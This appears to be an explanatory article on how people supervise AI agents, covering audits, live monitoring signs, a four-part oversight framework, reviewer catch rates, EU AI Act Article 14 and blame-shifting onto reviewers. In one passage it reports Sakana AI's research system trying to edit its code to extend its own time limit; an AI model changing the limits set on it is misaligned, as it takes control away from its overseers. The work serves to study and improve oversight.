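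Suppose five flies in a video move at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 millimeters per second, and an agent asked for their average speed measures only the third fly. It reports 8, which is the correct average, so checking the number would not reveal the fault. In the next video, the agent may choose the fly moving at 12 and report the wrong average.

The team found this error by auditing, which means reconstructing what an agent did after it has finished. An audit can uncover a bad method behind a good result, but it comes too late to prevent harm, and the records can be very long. Passi and Singh describe another study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

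A supervisor who monitors a run as it happens has time to step in, but has to interpret the information while the agent keeps working. A few well-chosen signs help more than a complete feed. The laboratory's lead researcher demonstrated one for a task in which an agent labels whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging at each moment of its walk. A plot of the left and right legs should show one line rising as the other falls, because a walking fly alternates its legs. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the labeling started.

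The same plot can fail to show a smaller error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. An agent that passes data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the lines in the plot still alternate.

Supervisors can also steer an agent beforehand with limits and instructions. The team disagreed about how much to put in a prompt, because a short one left the agent to guess at the method, while a detailed one risked giving away the solution, so that the test would measure the scientists' work instead of the agent's. Giving away the solution is fine in ordinary use, but a person who has to foresee and write down every step has already done much of the job. Limits can also fail if the agent can change them. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research,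 some experiments exceeded their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

From this work and earlier research, Passi and Singh derive four components of effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do, how it works and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its results.
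- **Control:** the user can restrict its tools, data and actions.
- **Intervention:** the user can pause, redirect or reverse its work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three. In the products they observed, companies put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than an understandable record of the agent's actions.

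The framework is a way of finding gaps, and the fieldwork doesn't test whether meeting all four conditions helps supervisors catch more errors. In the fly cases, scientific knowledge mattered most. The scientists found the errors because they knew how flies walk and how to average measurements from several animals, and familiarity with agents alone would not have been enough.

### Keeping supervisors able to supervise

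Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to software and working conditions. To maintain skills, they recommend retraining and regular practice at the task without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. For programmers, this could mean fixing some faults by hand. Half a day of this each week would take up a tenth of their working time, and they would get noticeably less done if the agent is much faster.

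An agent can help people regain awareness by finishing a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the reviewer judges related actions together. Organizations can divide long or risky runs into shifts, but they would need to allow time for the handover, for the same reason that plant operators came in early.

The paper recommends adding deliberate friction at important moments to counter deference. A reviewer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The experiment in which questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on AI-written plans gives this idea some support, at least for writing tasks. Friction on every action would be unbearable, and people may prefer systems that don't make them think, even if they make more mistakes with those systems.

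Breaks and rotation between tasks address fatigue. Other proposals are that the person who reviews an agent's work shouldn't benefit from approving it, and that an employer who wants careful review shouldn't set targets for the volume of output.

An organization can check whether any of this works by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. This catch rate would be far more informative than an approval rate, but estimating it precisely takes many planted errors. If a reviewer sees one a day and catches 10 of 20 in a month, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 30% to 70%. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% with 80% probability, the organization would need about 390 planted errors before the change and as many after it. Pooling results across a team makes this feasible.

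Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. An organization could reduce this risk by telling reviewers after each test that the error was planted. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers might then try to improve their scores without reviewing more carefully. If managers track how long each review takes, for example, a reviewer can leave the window open and do something else.

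Most of these proposals come from research on older automation and on AI advice. They are reasonable to try, but their effect on people who supervise agents is still largely untested.

The paper also answers several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, so current difficulties may be temporary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, which the user has to authorize while keeping track of a plan in progress. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The comparison with search engines shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Experienced Claude Code users already supervise differently from new ones, though the available data can't show whether they catch more errors.

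Better explanations and logs would solve only part of the problem, according to the paper, because users rarely study explanations in detail and a wrong explanation can mislead them. In the trace studies, clearer displays saved time but hardly improved accuracy, which supports this point. A display also can't increase the time a reviewer has available or give them authority they lack.

### What European law requires

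Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and intervene or stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

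Whether the rules cover a system depends mainly on what it is for, not on whether it is an agent. National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The rules would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that buys museum tickets.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). A broader duty already requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate them.

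The abilities that Article 14 requires of overseers match the research well. But it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, and overseers can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such frameworks for barely addressing whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. For example, an employer could give a trained reviewer a stop button and still send them 100 cases an hour.

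### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. A requirement for human oversight can then make a flawed system look acceptable, and it shifts responsibility from the officials and companies behind the system to the person at the screen.

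Suppose an agency is considering a system that gets 1,000 of every 10,000 decisions wrong. It might reject the system for that reason. If it instead adds a reviewer who corrects 15% of the errors, 850 wrong decisions remain, but the system is much easier to defend because a person has approved each one.

Passi and Singh call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term Madeleine Clare Elish coined. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the people who designed the system or chose to use it.

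Green argues that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. He wrote about government algorithms, which mostly give advice, but the argument is at least as strong for agents, because their reviewers have more steps to follow and less time for each.

Pan argues in The Business Times that a human checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything. He works for a company that sells software for AI systems and offers no data on this point, but his argument doesn't depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. A rejected job applicant needs someone who can explain the decision, reconsider it and answer for it if it was unlawful. Bainbridge also expected people to remain part of automated systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk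 ones without them.

The person responsible for an agent can be someone other than the one who approves each action. A manager, for example, can be responsible for choosing the applicant-ranking agent, deciding what it may do alone and giving reviewers enough time. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, require it to repeat work or contest its results. A reviewer with those powers and a manageable number of cases can fairly be held responsible for what they approve. If the reviewer has 36 seconds per applicant and no power to halt the agent, the manager who set that pace should be held responsible for the mistakes.
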